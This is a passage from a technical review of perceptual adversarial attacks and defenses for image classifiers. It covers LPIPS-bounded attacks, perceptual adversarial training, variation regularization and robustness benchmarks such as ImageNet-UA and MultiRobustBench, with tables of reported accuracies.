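| L2 | 40.6% | 59.0% | 88.5% |
| JPEG | 19.5% | 25.2% | 44.0% |
| StAdv | 28.1% | 34.7% | 55.4% |
| ReColorAdv | – | 14.8% | 30.8% |
| PPGD | 47.9% and 68.6% | – | – |
| LPA | – | 76.5% | 100% |

PPGD appears twice in the first column because people rarely noticed it at either of its two lower budgets. At its largest budget, PPGD succeeded 91.8% of the time, and 25% noticed it. LPA at its middle budget succeeded 98.4% of the time, and 27% noticed it.

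The two LPIPS attacks outperform the others in every column where they appear. L2 is the strongest of the rest, which is a point in favor of the old bound. In the last column, choosing between L2 and L-infinity makes about as much difference as choosing between L2 and LPIPS does in the other columns.

LPA looks much stronger than PPGD at the same LPIPS budget, but most of that lead disappears when their changes are equally visible. Linear interpolation between PPGD's results at noticed rates of 9% and 25% gives a success rate of about 76% at a noticed rate of 14%, almost exactly LPA's figure. LPA seems stronger mainly because it makes more visible changes within the same budget. This matters less to a defender, who must withstand any attack within the budget, than to anyone who assumes that a budget of 0.5 means a fixed degree of visibility.

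Each attack also targeted a different classifier. A low success rate for the JPEG attack may mean that the attack is weak or that adversarial training works well against it, and the table doesn't show which. Laidlaw and colleagues also ran LPA against classifiers trained on other attacks, and it reduced the accuracy of most of them to near zero.

Laidlaw and colleagues also compared which ImageNet-100 images were vulnerable to L2 attacks, to StAdv's spatial changes and to LPA. The L2 and StAdv groups overlapped only partly, so a defense against one leaves many images exposed to the other. Nearly every image in either group was also vulnerable to LPA, and LPA fooled the classifier on images that withstood both. They say this supports their claim that the neural perceptual threat model, the set of images within an LPIPS budget, covers narrower threat models.

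The overlap is weak evidence for that claim. At the middle budget, LPA reduced every ImageNet-100 classifier they tested to 2.4% accuracy or less. An attack that fools a classifier on almost every image will also succeed on almost every image that is vulnerable to another attack. The threat model contains the L2 and spatial attacks only if the images they produce lie within the LPIPS budget, and on CIFAR-10 many probably do not. There, images from four narrower attacks had an average AlexNet distance of 1.13, more than twice the budget of 0.5 that Laidlaw and colleagues use for PPGD and LPA.

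### Penalties, thresholds and scores in later attacks

*Nightshade* (2023) uses the excess penalty beyond classifiers, to poison the training data of image generators. The method alters a picture so that a generator's feature extractor confuses it with a different concept, and penalizes any LPIPS distance above 0.07. The limit is there so that people who collect the picture for training see nothing odd. The 0.07 threshold may be on a different scale from Laidlaw and colleagues' budgets.

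More recent attacks on classifiers often use perceptual distances more loosely. *DASH* (Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues, 2025) combines ten existing methods, including PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack (CW), a 2017 method that penalizes the L2 norm. At each stage, DASH runs all ten on the current image, averages their outputs with learned weights, and passes the result to the next stage. It learns the weights by minimizing the sum of 1 − SSIM and 1.3 times the classifier's confidence in the right label, so it trades similarity off against misclassification and has no fixed similarity budget. Bisecting toward the original image can enforce a strict SSIM or LPIPS budget, though the attack then succeeds somewhat less often. Nafi and colleagues say such clipping is impossible.

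Nafi and colleagues report that DASH has a 97.6% success rate against a CIFAR-10 network by Bartoldson and colleagues, at an average SSIM of 0.94. This is consistent with the network's high robust accuracy at 8/255, because DASH can exceed that bound. Each of its L-infinity methods can change a pixel value by up to 7/255 per stage, and these changes can add up across stages. Against a CIFAR-100 network, going from one stage to two raised the average success rate from 52% to 99% and lowered SSIM from 0.985 to 0.946.

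A carefully tuned CW attack succeeded on 97.3% of images against the same CIFAR-10 network. Its images were closer to the originals than DASH's by SSIM (0.953 against 0.939) but farther from them by LPIPS (0.021 against 0.013). DASH has a clearer advantage when a defender processes the image first. After JPEG compression, DASH still succeeded on 97.3% of images, while CW fell to 61.6%.

Attacks that don't share a budget have to be compared on both success and similarity. *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025) plots success against similarity for several attacks, most of them built on image generators. Its method usually succeeds more often than the closest competing attack at similar LPIPS distances, while the attack with the lowest LPIPS distances also succeeds least often.

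Another approach is to set a similarity threshold and count only the successes that meet it. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Khine, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for an attacker who sees only the classifier's chosen label. The attack encodes the photograph as a short vector and searches for a nearby vector whose decoded image differs in a useful way. It then adds only the difference between the two decoded images to the original photograph, so the blur from decoding mostly cancels out. After 5,000 queries, the images have an SSIM above 0.99 and an LPIPS distance below 0.01. However, the search minimizes the distance between encoded vectors, and the paper uses SSIM and LPIPS only to evaluate the results. Such a threshold can understate a classifier's weakness, because an image that fails it counts as a failed attack even if a search that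 optimized SSIM would have found one that passed.

A low LPIPS distance needs careful interpretation even when LPIPS is used only to evaluate an attack, not to bound it. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) capped how far L1 attacks could change any single color value, which forced them to spread the change over more pixels. On ImageNet, a cap of 4/255 cut one attack's median LPIPS distance by 68% and its median DISTS distance by 62%. The paper reports these figures as lower measured distortion and explicitly states that they are not evidence that people can't see the changes.

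*Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) reports a study in which eight participants saw one image at a time and judged whether it was original or modified. They called 91.5% of the untouched images original, and 57.0% of those from DiffAttack, which uses an image generator. For each of the other three attacks, including the paper's own, the figure was between 11.5% and 19.2%. Participants had no original to compare with, so the study measures whether an image looks natural, not whether it matches the original. Eight participants are also too few to separate attacks with similar scores. The paper plots each attack's success rate against these human judgments, so the comparison does not depend on a similarity metric.

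## Perceptual adversarial training

Laidlaw and colleagues also use LPIPS-bounded attacks to generate training images, a method they call perceptual adversarial training (PAT). They hoped that a classifier trained to withstand small LPIPS changes would also withstand kinds of attack it had not been trained on, though earlier work gave some reason for doubt.

### Noise and movement in one attack

*Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Manoj et al., 2019) builds attacks out of layers, each with its own limit. A noise layer changes each color value by up to 8 levels out of 255. A movement layer, the StAdv attack, shifts the point from which each pixel takes its color by up to 1.6 pixels, with a penalty that keeps neighboring movements similar. Other layers rotate the whole image by up to 7.5 degrees or shift it by up to 3.2 pixels. The image passes through the chosen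 layers in turn, and PGD adjusts all their settings together.

Jordan and colleagues proved that combining noise and movement can produce images that neither can produce alone. Suppose noise can change each pixel by at most 8 levels and movement can shift it by at most 0.4 pixels. Only noise can change a pixel by 8 levels where neighboring pixels differ by less than 10, and only movement can change a pixel by more than 8 levels at an edge of more than 20. Most photographs have both smooth regions and edges like these.

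They then trained ResNet-32 networks on CIFAR-10 against different attacks. The table shows each network's accuracy on unaltered images and under attack.

| Trained against | Unaltered | Noise | StAdv | Noise and StAdv combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92.4% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| Noise | 81.3% | 38.1% | 14.0% | 5.4% |
| StAdv | 83.6% | 0.4% | 23.9% | 0.1% |
| Noise and StAdv combined | 82.1% | 36.7% | 24.3% | 9.7% |

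Jordan and colleagues concluded that networks are robust only to the classes of attack used in their training. The StAdv-trained network fits this conclusion well, since noise defeats it almost completely, but the noise-trained network keeps 14.0% accuracy against StAdv. Training on the combination lowered accuracy only slightly against either attack alone, but the combined attack still cut accuracy to 9.7%.

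Jordan and colleagues used LPIPS and SSIM to measure the results, not to limit the training attacks, and found that a combined attack can be both stronger and closer to the original image. Adding 0.4 pixels of movement to the noise attack lowered the accuracy of the network trained on both from 36.1% to 22.8%, while the average LPIPS distance fell by 7%. They also ran an attack that penalized LPIPS directly and put no limit on the noise. It fooled the noise-trained network on every image they tried, but they did not train a network against it.

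### Training within an LPIPS budget

PAT keeps the min-max formula of Mądry and colleagues, with the images inside an LPIPS budget as the allowed set. The inner maximization needs a cheap attack because training repeats it for every batch. Fast-LPA takes ten gradient steps on the same penalized loss as LPA but runs only one round. At step t, the penalty weight and the step length in LPIPS distance are

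$$\lambda_t = 10^{\,t/10} \qquad\qquad \eta_t = \epsilon \cdot 0.1^{\,t/10}$$

The penalty for exceeding the budget therefore grows tenfold while the steps shrink to a tenth of their length. Early steps can leave the allowed set with little penalty, and later ones pull the image back toward it. Fast-LPA omits the final projection, so the image can still end up outside the set. Laidlaw and colleagues consider this acceptable for training but not for evaluation.

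Self-bounded PAT computes the LPIPS distance with the classifier being trained, so the distance changes as the classifier learns. AlexNet-bounded PAT computes it with a fixed AlexNet. The Fast-LPA attack takes 21 forward and 11 backward passes per image in the self-bounded version, and 31 forward and 21 backward passes in the AlexNet-bounded version. Ten-step PGD takes 10 of each.

Laidlaw and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one GPU to train a self-bounded ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, and about five days on four GPUs for ImageNet-100. They describe PAT as nearly as fast as ordinary adversarial training, but this is true only if the ordinary training also uses many steps. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, report that a smaller network took 9.4 hours to train on CIFAR-10 with PAT and 1.3 hours with one-step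 Lp attacks.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the classifiers against four attacks that PAT does not use: AutoAttack with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, AutoAttack with an L2 budget of 1 (twice the usual one), StAdv, and the recoloring attack ReColorAdv. Union accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly under all four. They also ran PPGD and LPA at an AlexNet distance of 0.5, but did not count these two attacks toward the union.

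| Training | Unaltered | Union | L-infinity | L2 | StAdv | ReColorAdv | LPA | PPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity | 86.8% | 1.0% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| L2 | 85.0% | 4.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% | 0.3% | 6.3% |
| All four attacks | 84.0% | 21.4% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 1.1% | 8.6% |
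| PAT, self-bounded | 82.4% | 21.9% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 2.1% | 13.1% |
| PAT, AlexNet | 71.6% | 27.8% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 9.8% | 26.6% |

The "all four" network trained on whichever attack raised the loss most for each image. This method was the best of three ways to train on several attacks at once. Averaging the four losses gave a union accuracy of 14.7%, and picking an attack at random gave 0.7%.

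Self-bounded PAT did about as well as the "all four" network on both unaltered images and the union, without training on any of the test attacks and in about a quarter of the time. AlexNet-bounded PAT gained another six points on the union but misclassified 28% of unaltered images, compared with 5% for ordinary training. Both versions did much worse than L-infinity training on L-infinity attacks, so someone who expects only those attacks would do better to train against them.

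LPA still fooled the best classifier on 90% of images. Manifold regularization, a defense that doesn't train on attacked images, had 9.1% accuracy against LPA, almost as high as AlexNet-bounded PAT's. Its accuracy on unaltered images was similar (72.1%), but its union accuracy was lower (21.2%).

### How much depends on the training budget

On CIFAR-10, self-bounded PAT used a budget of 0.5 and AlexNet-bounded PAT used a budget of 1. When Laidlaw and colleagues lowered the AlexNet-bounded budget to 0.7, accuracy on unaltered images rose to 80.0% and union accuracy fell to 16.7%. The AlexNet-bounded version's lead therefore seems to come from its larger budget rather than from a better measure of similarity.

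The missing projection also matters, because it allows larger changes than the stated budget. Adding a projection to self-bounded training cut union accuracy from 21.9% to 5.8%, and training without a projection at a smaller budget of 0.4 gave 4.9%. A modest reduction in the size of the training changes therefore removed most of the gain. Nearly all of the loss came from lower accuracy on StAdv, which fell from 46.4% to 17.9% with the projection and to 10.3% at the smaller budget.

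PAT also attacks only the training images that the classifier labels correctly. Attacking every training image raised self-bounded union accuracy to 26.8%, close to the AlexNet result, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 74.5%. Most of the changes that improved PAT's union accuracy in these experiments also lowered its accuracy on unaltered images.

### Results on ImageNet-100

For ImageNet-100, Laidlaw and colleagues used the medium budgets from their human study and added the JPEG attack, so union accuracy covers five attacks. The training commands in their released code, *perceptual advex*, set a budget of 0.25 for both versions of PAT.

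| Training | Unaltered | L-infinity | L2 | JPEG | StAdv | ReColorAdv | Union | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| L2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| Random choice of the five | 78.6% | 38.3% | 26.4% | 61.3% | 1.4% | 32.5% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| PAT, self-bounded | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 53.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% | 2.4% |
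| PAT, AlexNet | 75.7% | 46.8% | 41.0% | 55.9% | 39.0% | 40.8% | 25.5% | 1.6% |

Ordinary training reached 89.1% accuracy on unaltered images and 0.0% on the union. Training on the worst of the five attacks for each image required too much compute at this scale, so the table omits this method, which was the strongest rival on CIFAR-10.

L2 training did slightly better than self-bounded PAT on the L-infinity, L2 and JPEG attacks. PAT's lead comes from StAdv and ReColorAdv, which move or recolor pixels. An image counts toward union accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack, so L2 training's union accuracy cannot exceed 22.8%, its accuracy on StAdv. AlexNet-bounded PAT comes closer to improving on L2 training without losing accuracy elsewhere. It roughly matched L2 training on unaltered images and on the L-infinity, L2 and JPEG attacks, and had twice the union accuracy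 of L2 training.

Laidlaw and colleagues also report unseen mean accuracy, which is each classifier's average accuracy over the attacks absent from its training. For classifiers trained on one attack, the published averages appear to be too low because they divide by the total number of attacks, including the one used in training. On CIFAR-10, the L2 network's accuracies on the other three attacks are 39.5%, 7.8% and 53.5%. Their mean is 33.6%, but the published figure is 25.3%. Correcting this shrinks PAT's best lead over L2 training from 23 points to 15 on CIFAR-10 and from 15 to 7 on ImageNet-100. The correction does not affect the union accuracies.

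### Independent retraining

In *ℓ∞-Robustness and Beyond* (2021), other researchers retrained AlexNet-bounded PAT to test a way of speeding it up. On CIFAR-10, with a training budget of 0.5, their classifier averaged 48.0% accuracy over the same four kinds of attack, almost the same as the original AlexNet version, and reached 86.0% on unaltered images. Its accuracy under LPA with a budget of 0.4 was 8.0%. They changed some of the attack budgets and did not report union accuracy, so these results don't prove that PAT can avoid losing accuracy on unaltered images.

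They also trained on 12 categories of ImageNet with the original budget of 0.25. This classifier kept only 19.3% accuracy against StAdv, even though 12 categories are easier to tell apart than 100 and the StAdv budget was 0.02, less than half the original StAdv budget. Two classifiers that trained mostly on selected halves of the data kept 37.5% and 35.8%. PAT's protection against spatial attacks, the source of most of its lead, may therefore vary a good deal between training runs.

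### Why PAT might cover several attacks

Laidlaw and colleagues explain the result by noting that attacks of similar visibility have similar LPIPS distances but very different Lp distances. Suppose a noise attack and a spatial attack are equally visible, with L2 distances of 1 and 5 and LPIPS distances of 0.9 and 1.1. An L2 budget that includes both must be at least 5, which also allows noise five times as strong as the noise attack. Training against such noise would ruin the classifier's ordinary accuracy. An LPIPS budget of 1.1 includes both attacks and allows only slightly stronger noise.

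The pattern on ImageNet-100 fits this explanation, since PAT gains most on the spatial and color attacks. But the explanation can't assume that PAT's training budget covered the test attacks, because on CIFAR-10 the average test attack exceeded that budget by 13% for the AlexNet version and by 76% for the self-bounded version. Either robustness extended some way past the budget or the missing projection made the actual training changes considerably larger, and probably both happened.

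Larger training changes also explain why PAT beat the specialists on CIFAR-10. PAT had 64.5% accuracy against StAdv, compared with 53.9% for StAdv training, and 71.0% against ReColorAdv, compared with 65.0% for ReColorAdv training. When Laidlaw and colleagues doubled the size of the changes allowed in the specialists' training, their accuracies rose to 76.1% and 81.2%, above PAT's. This did not help the specialists against other kinds of attack. The StAdv specialist still had 0.2% accuracy against L-infinity attacks, so training on larger changes of one kind does not replace training on several kinds.

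This last result and the other rows for single attacks agree with Jordan and colleagues. Accuracy was 4.8% against StAdv after L-infinity training, and 0.1% against L-infinity attacks after StAdv training. Jordan and colleagues trained on a few specified kinds of change, while PAT's LPIPS budget allows any mixture of noise, movement and recoloring that leaves the activations nearly unchanged. PAT is therefore better seen as widening the class of attacks used in training than as contradicting their conclusion.

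Training on a wider class is difficult because protection against one kind of change can weaken protection against another. Xie, He and Fang (2026), in *TaFD*, still find this conflict between L-infinity attacks and color changes on CIFAR-100. One joint training method kept 25.5% accuracy against L-infinity attacks and 2.9% against color changes, while another kept 4.7% and 30.3%. Their own method, which sends images to different parts of the network according to the likely kind of attack, kept 13.6% and 37.4%. They class PAT with the methods that broaden the training attacks without resolving the conflict.

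### What the five attacks can show

PAT did not train on images from any of the test attacks, so its union accuracies are evidence that robustness can carry over to other kinds of change. However, Laidlaw and colleagues measured the average LPIPS distance of the CIFAR-10 test attacks with each network, and cite the difference between the networks as their reason for giving the two versions of PAT different budgets. A defender who knows nothing about the attacks might choose a much worse budget, since using 0.4 instead of 0.5 lowers union accuracy by 17 points.

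Union accuracy also assumes that the attacker uses one method at a time. In the experiment by Jordan and colleagues, the network trained on noise and StAdv had 36.7% accuracy against noise and 24.3% against StAdv. Its union accuracy could be as high as 24.3%, but the combined attack reduced its accuracy to 9.7%. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test combinations of their five attacks, so a PAT classifier's accuracy against an attacker who mixes noise with movement could be well below 32.5%.

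Adding attacks to the set can only lower union accuracy, and the LPA results indicate how far it might fall. If the LPIPS budget of 0.5 approximates the set of imperceptible changes, as Laidlaw and colleagues argue, then PAT classifiers are robust on at most 2.4% of ImageNet-100 images and 9.8% of CIFAR-10 images. If those figures are rejected because people noticed LPA's changes 27% of the time, then the budget is too large to represent imperceptible changes. The evidence therefore can't show both that the LPIPS budget closely matches human vision and that PAT classifiers are broadly robust. The result also depends on the metric used to bound the attack, and PAT classifiers are highly vulnerable to attacks bounded by *R-LPIPS* too.

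Laidlaw and colleagues recommend LPA as a quick stand-in for testing many attacks, because the classifiers that were most accurate against LPA also had the best union accuracy. The two accuracies are only loosely related, however. On CIFAR-10, manifold regularization had 9.1% accuracy against LPA and self-bounded PAT had 2.1%, but their union accuracies were within one percentage point of each other.

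Testing each attack at a single budget is a further limitation, since a classifier's accuracy may hold at one strength and fall sharply at a slightly greater one. The later benchmark *MultiRobustBench* (2023) tests LPIPS attacks at 20 budgets from 0.025 to 0.5.

### Blur, fog and other common corruptions

Laidlaw and colleagues also tested PAT on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-100-C, collections of test images with 15 types of random corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, at five levels of severity. They measured relative corruption error, which is the increase in a classifier's error on corrupted images divided by the increase for an ordinary AlexNet. Kireev and colleagues later measured plain accuracy on the same collections.

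| Training | Relative error, CIFAR-10-C | Relative error, ImageNet-100-C | Accuracy, CIFAR-10-C | Accuracy, ImageNet-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.59 | 0.55 | 74.6% | 47.5% |
| L2 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 83.4% | 48.4% |
| PAT | 0.50 | 0.37 | 80.6% | 45.2% |

PAT has the lowest, and so best, relative error of the three, but not the highest accuracy. Relative error depends on how much accuracy a classifier loses on corrupted images, so a classifier that was inaccurate to begin with can score well. Kireev and colleagues point out that a classifier that always gives the same answer would get a perfect score of zero. In their ImageNet-100 results, the PAT classifier's accuracy fell 26 points, from 71.5% on unaltered images to 45.2% on corrupted ones. The ordinary classifier's accuracy fell 39 points, from 86.6% to 47.5%, but was still higher than PAT's on the corrupted images.

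The ImageNet-100 comparison is somewhat unfair to PAT. Kireev and colleagues tuned the budgets of the other methods for corruptions but used the PAT classifier that Laidlaw and colleagues had released, which is also a larger network. On CIFAR-10 they tuned PAT too, trying budgets between 0.005 and 0.08, far below the 0.5 that works best against deliberate attacks. Lp training also handles corruptions better with a smaller budget. An L-infinity budget of 1/255 gave 82.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, while the usual 8/255 gave 73.8%, slightly worse than ordinary training.

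Kireev and colleagues also found a faster way to use LPIPS in training. They change the original image's activations directly, whether or not any image could produce the result, instead of searching for an image whose activations differ. One gradient step is then enough, and training on CIFAR-10 took 1.8 hours, compared with 9.4 for PAT. Accuracy on corrupted images was 84.1% on CIFAR-10 and 48.8% on ImageNet-100, in both cases less than a point higher than with L2 training.

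## Later tests of perceptual training against unseen attacks

Laidlaw and colleagues tested PAT on attacks they chose themselves. Other researchers have since tested it on their own attacks, including artificial snow, colored polygons and smoothly warped images. A classifier's accuracy in such a test depends on whether its training budget covers the altered images, how well it withstands attacks within that budget, and whether the test attack searches thoroughly enough to find its mistakes. Even a classifier whose training budget covers every test image may fail on most of them.

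### Variation

In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) asked when robustness to a known set of changes should extend to a larger, unknown set. They call an attack unforeseen when it can make every change allowed in training and others as well. Laidlaw and colleagues use "unseen" more loosely, for any attack absent from training, even one weaker than the training attack.

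The answer by Dai and colleagues depends on variation, the largest spread of a network's features within a threat model. If h turns an image into a list of features, the variation over a threat model N is

$$V(h,N) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\; \max_{x_1,x_2 \in N(x)} \|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\|_2$$

Suppose the threat model allows three versions of a picture, with features (2, 1), (1.5, 1.2) and (0.5, 2). The largest distance between any two is 1.8, between (2, 1) and (0.5, 2). The variation is the average of this largest distance over all pictures.

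Let L_S and L_T be the classifier's average worst-case losses under the two threat models. Dai and colleagues proved that

$$L_T - L_S \;\le\; \rho\,\sigma\, V(h,T)$$

Here σ limits how fast the classifier's outputs can change with its features, and ρ limits how fast the loss can change with the outputs. For an image x, let z be the image in T with the highest loss. Since x is in S, the worst loss in S is at least the loss on x, so the gap between the worst losses in T and S is at most the difference between the losses on z and x. That difference is at most ρσ times the distance between their features. Since both images are in T, this distance is at most the largest spread within T.

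The bound limits only the gap between the two losses. A network that gives every image the same output has zero variation and no gap, but it is useless as a classifier. The bound can also be loose, as Dai and colleagues acknowledge. With cross-entropy loss, and with the outputs themselves as the features, ρσ is √2, so a variation of 3 allows a gap of up to 4.2, which is more than the total loss of 2.3 for a classifier that assigns equal probability to ten labels.

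The defender can't measure variation over T without knowing T. Dai and colleagues therefore assume an expansion function s, which turns variation over S into an upper limit on variation over T for every network of the kind considered. The function s must increase with its input, never be smaller than its input, and approach zero as its input does. If such a function exists, the defender can lower the limit on the gap by lowering variation over S, without knowing the attack.

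The function does not always exist. For example, if S contains only the unaltered picture, every network has zero variation over S, however much it varies over T. For linear feature extractors, Dai and colleagues proved that a linear function exists between Lp sets if the extractor doesn't stretch some directions vastly more than others. They have no proof for deep networks, so they measured variation over S and T in 315 saved versions of ResNet-18 networks for each of two training sets and found the lowest straight line above all the points.

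| Training set S | Larger set T | Slope of the line |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity 8/255 | L-infinity 16/255 | 1.72 |
| L-infinity 8/255 | Adds L2 changes up to 0.5 | 1.00 |
| L2 0.5 | L2 1 | 1.14 |
| L2 0.5 | Adds L-infinity changes up to 8/255 | 16.12 |

The last slope, 16, supports the theory least. An L-infinity change of 8/255 has an L2 length of at most 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image, so a linear network's variation could grow by a factor of at most 3.5. A factor of 16 means that the networks' outputs can change much faster outside the set they trained on. The slopes also describe only networks that Dai and colleagues trained, whereas the theory needs a limit that holds for every network the training might produce.

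### Penalizing variation during training

Dai and colleagues turned the bound into a training method, variation regularization (VR), by adding a penalty to the adversarial training formula:

$$\min_f \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x_i)} \ell(f(x'),y_i) \;+\; \lambda \max_{x',x''\in S(x_i)} \|h(x')-h(x'')\|_2\Big]$$

To estimate the penalty for an Lp bound, they run PGD on two copies of each training image at once and push the copies' features apart. In their main experiments, the features are the classifier's scores for each label. The weight λ sets how strongly training penalizes the spread.

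The first test used ordinary Lp training. In the table, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with L2 changes of up to 0.5 is tested against larger budgets of 12/255 in L-infinity and 1 in L2, and against StAdv and ReColorAdv. Each attack column gives the share of images the model classifies correctly under both the named attack and the training attack. The middle rows come from the longer version of *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*.

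| λ | Unaltered | L-infinity | L2 | StAdv | ReColorAdv | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 6.4% | 34.7% | 0.8% | 66.5% | 0.3% |
| 0.25 | 87.5% | 11.6% | 39.1% | 10.8% | 68.5% | 6.1% |
| 0.5 | 85.8% | 13.4% | 41.9% | 20.1% | 68.7% | 9.3% |
| 1 | 85.2% | 13.4% | 40.7% | 34.4% | 67.3% | 11.8% |

Most of the gain comes from higher accuracy against StAdv. Accuracy on unaltered images drops only slightly here, but it dropped more with L-infinity training, from 82.8% to 72.9%, while union accuracy rose from 2.5% to 12.6%. On CIFAR-100, the penalty raised union accuracy by less than three points.

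#### PAT with the penalty

They then added the penalty to AlexNet-bounded PAT. The union here covers the four attacks used by Laidlaw and colleagues, who also reported the figures for budget 1 without the penalty. PPGD and LPA have a budget of 0.5 in every column.

| Accuracy on | Budget 0.5, λ = 0 | Budget 0.5, λ = 0.1 | Budget 1, λ = 0 | Budget 1, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 86.6% | 85.1% | 71.6% | 72.5% |
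| L-infinity | 38.8% | 31.4% | 28.7% | 29.4% |
| L2 | 44.3% | 37.1% | 33.3% | 35.1% |
| StAdv | 5.8% | 44.9% | 64.5% | 61.8% |
| ReColorAdv | 60.8% | 80.5% | 67.5% | 70.7% |
| Union | 2.1% | 24.9% | 27.8% | 28.8% |
| PPGD | 16.2% | 48.7% | 26.6% | 56.9% |
| LPA | 2.2% | 29.7% | 9.8% | 30.8% |

At a budget of 1, accuracy against LPA rises from 9.8% to 30.8%, the 21-point gain that Dai and colleagues highlight, but union accuracy rises by only one point. The penalty made the classifier much more robust within its LPIPS budget but hardly more robust to the four narrower attacks. Robustness within a perceptual budget therefore does not reliably indicate robustness to the attacks that the budget is supposed to represent.

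At budget 0.5 without the penalty, PAT's union accuracy is 2.1%, lower than the 4.0% that Laidlaw and colleagues got from plain L2 training. The penalty raises it to 24.9% and lowers accuracy on unaltered images by only 1.5 points. This may be the penalty's most useful result, since plain PAT needed the larger budget and lost 15 points on unaltered images to reach a similar union accuracy. However, the benefit appears abruptly as λ increases. With λ at 0.05 instead of 0.1, union accuracy was 3.7% and LPA accuracy was still 2.2%.

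The LPA figures have also been checked less thoroughly than the Lp ones. A classifier can reduce the spread of its scores by shrinking them all, which may weaken the signal a gradient attack follows without making the classifier harder to fool. AutoAttack guards against this because one of its four attacks uses no gradients. PPGD and LPA both follow gradients, so a better search might lower the 30.8% figure.

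### ImageNet-UA

The benchmark ImageNet-UA tests classifiers on attacks that don't look like faint noise. Its first version, introduced by Kang, Sun and colleagues in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), used L1 changes, warping, JPEG changes, fog, snow and Gabor noise, a pattern of small stripes. The fog and snow attacks adjust the fog or snowflakes to cause an error, rather than placing them at random, and are run at six strengths. A score of 100 means that a classifier is as accurate against an attack as the best classifier trained on that attack.

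Tests on ImageNet-100 that predate perceptual adversarial training (PAT) provide a baseline for it. Raising the L-infinity training budget from 4/255 to 16/255 increased the score on L-infinity attacks from 72.1 to 89.1 but lowered the average on the six unforeseen attacks from 42.3 to 37.5. A larger L-infinity budget can therefore make a classifier more specialized instead of more robust in general. L2 training did better on the unforeseen attacks, averaging 50.7 at a budget of 9.4.

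Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark in 2023 around eight main attacks. The attacks are snow, Gabor noise, warping, JPEG changes, Wood (rings like the grain of a plank), Glitch (gray bars with shifted colors), Kaleidoscope (colored polygons) and Pixel (blocks of lower resolution). Each attack runs PGD on the settings of the effect rather than on the pixels. The UA2 score is the average accuracy over the eight attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues compared PAT with other training methods using ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet-100.

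| Training | Unaltered | UA2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.7% | 3.2% |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 79.7% | 17.5% |
| L2, 18.8 | 71.6% | 25.0% |
| PAT | 75.0% | 26.2% |
| PAT with VR | 69.4% | 29.5% |

PAT leads L2 training by 1.2 points on UA2. The main text reports a lead of 3.6 points over an Lp baseline of 22.6%, but the full results include the L2 network at 25.0%. PAT is also 3.4 points more accurate on unaltered images, so it is the better classifier of the two, though the difference is far smaller than its lead in union accuracy in the tests by Laidlaw and colleagues. Adding VR raises UA2 by another 3.3 points but lowers accuracy on unaltered images by 5.6 points.

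These attacks leave the label intact but are easy to see. In a study by Kaufmann and colleagues, four people labeled each image, and the majority was right on 95.4% of unaltered images and 91.2% of attacked ones. For Glitch, the majority was right on only 80.2%, and the raters marked 16% of the images as too corrupted or ambiguous. The attacked images belong to the unrestricted threat model, and a photograph covered in polygons is unlikely to fit within an LPIPS budget small enough to train on. If PAT's budget covers few of these images, its modest lead is about what one would expect.

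#### Could a larger perceptual budget cover visible changes?

Muthukumar and colleagues offer some evidence that a DreamSim threshold can separate common image corruptions from changes of label. They applied 30 kinds of corruption, such as blur, frost and pixelation, at five strengths each to 5,000 ImageNet photographs. They also measured the distance between photographs with different labels. A DreamSim threshold of 0.25 included most of the corruptions and excluded the typical change from one label to another. L-infinity has no such threshold, because many corruptions change some pixel values as much as replacing the photograph does. Severe weather effects and severe digital changes, such as low contrast, fell outside both the DreamSim and L-infinity bounds.

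The test is fairly easy, since a metric only has to rate a blurred rose hip as closer to the original than a photograph of something else. It also uses averages over random corruptions, not images that an attacker searched for. A budget wide enough to include these corruptions would contain many more adversarial images than PAT's budget, and PAT already fails on most of the images that LPA finds within PAT's smaller budget.

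### MultiRobustBench

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal also worked on *MultiRobustBench*, which tests 16 CIFAR-10 classifiers on 180 attacks, made up of nine types at 20 strengths each. The types are L1, L2, L-infinity, StAdv, ReColorAdv, an elastic attack that warps the image smoothly, two JPEG attacks, and LPIPS-bounded attacks, which combine PPGD and LPA.

The benchmark divides a classifier's accuracy on each attack by that of a ResNet-18 trained on that attack, then multiplies by 100. This keeps the hardest attacks from dominating the overall score, as they would with plain accuracy. If the ResNet-18 gets 60% accuracy and the tested classifier gets 30%, the score for that attack is 50. One leaderboard ranks classifiers by their average score across attacks, and the other by their lowest.

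| Training | Unaltered | Average score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, L2 and L-infinity together, extra data | 88.9% | 67.8 | – |
| L2, a million generated images | 91.8% | 65.4 | – |
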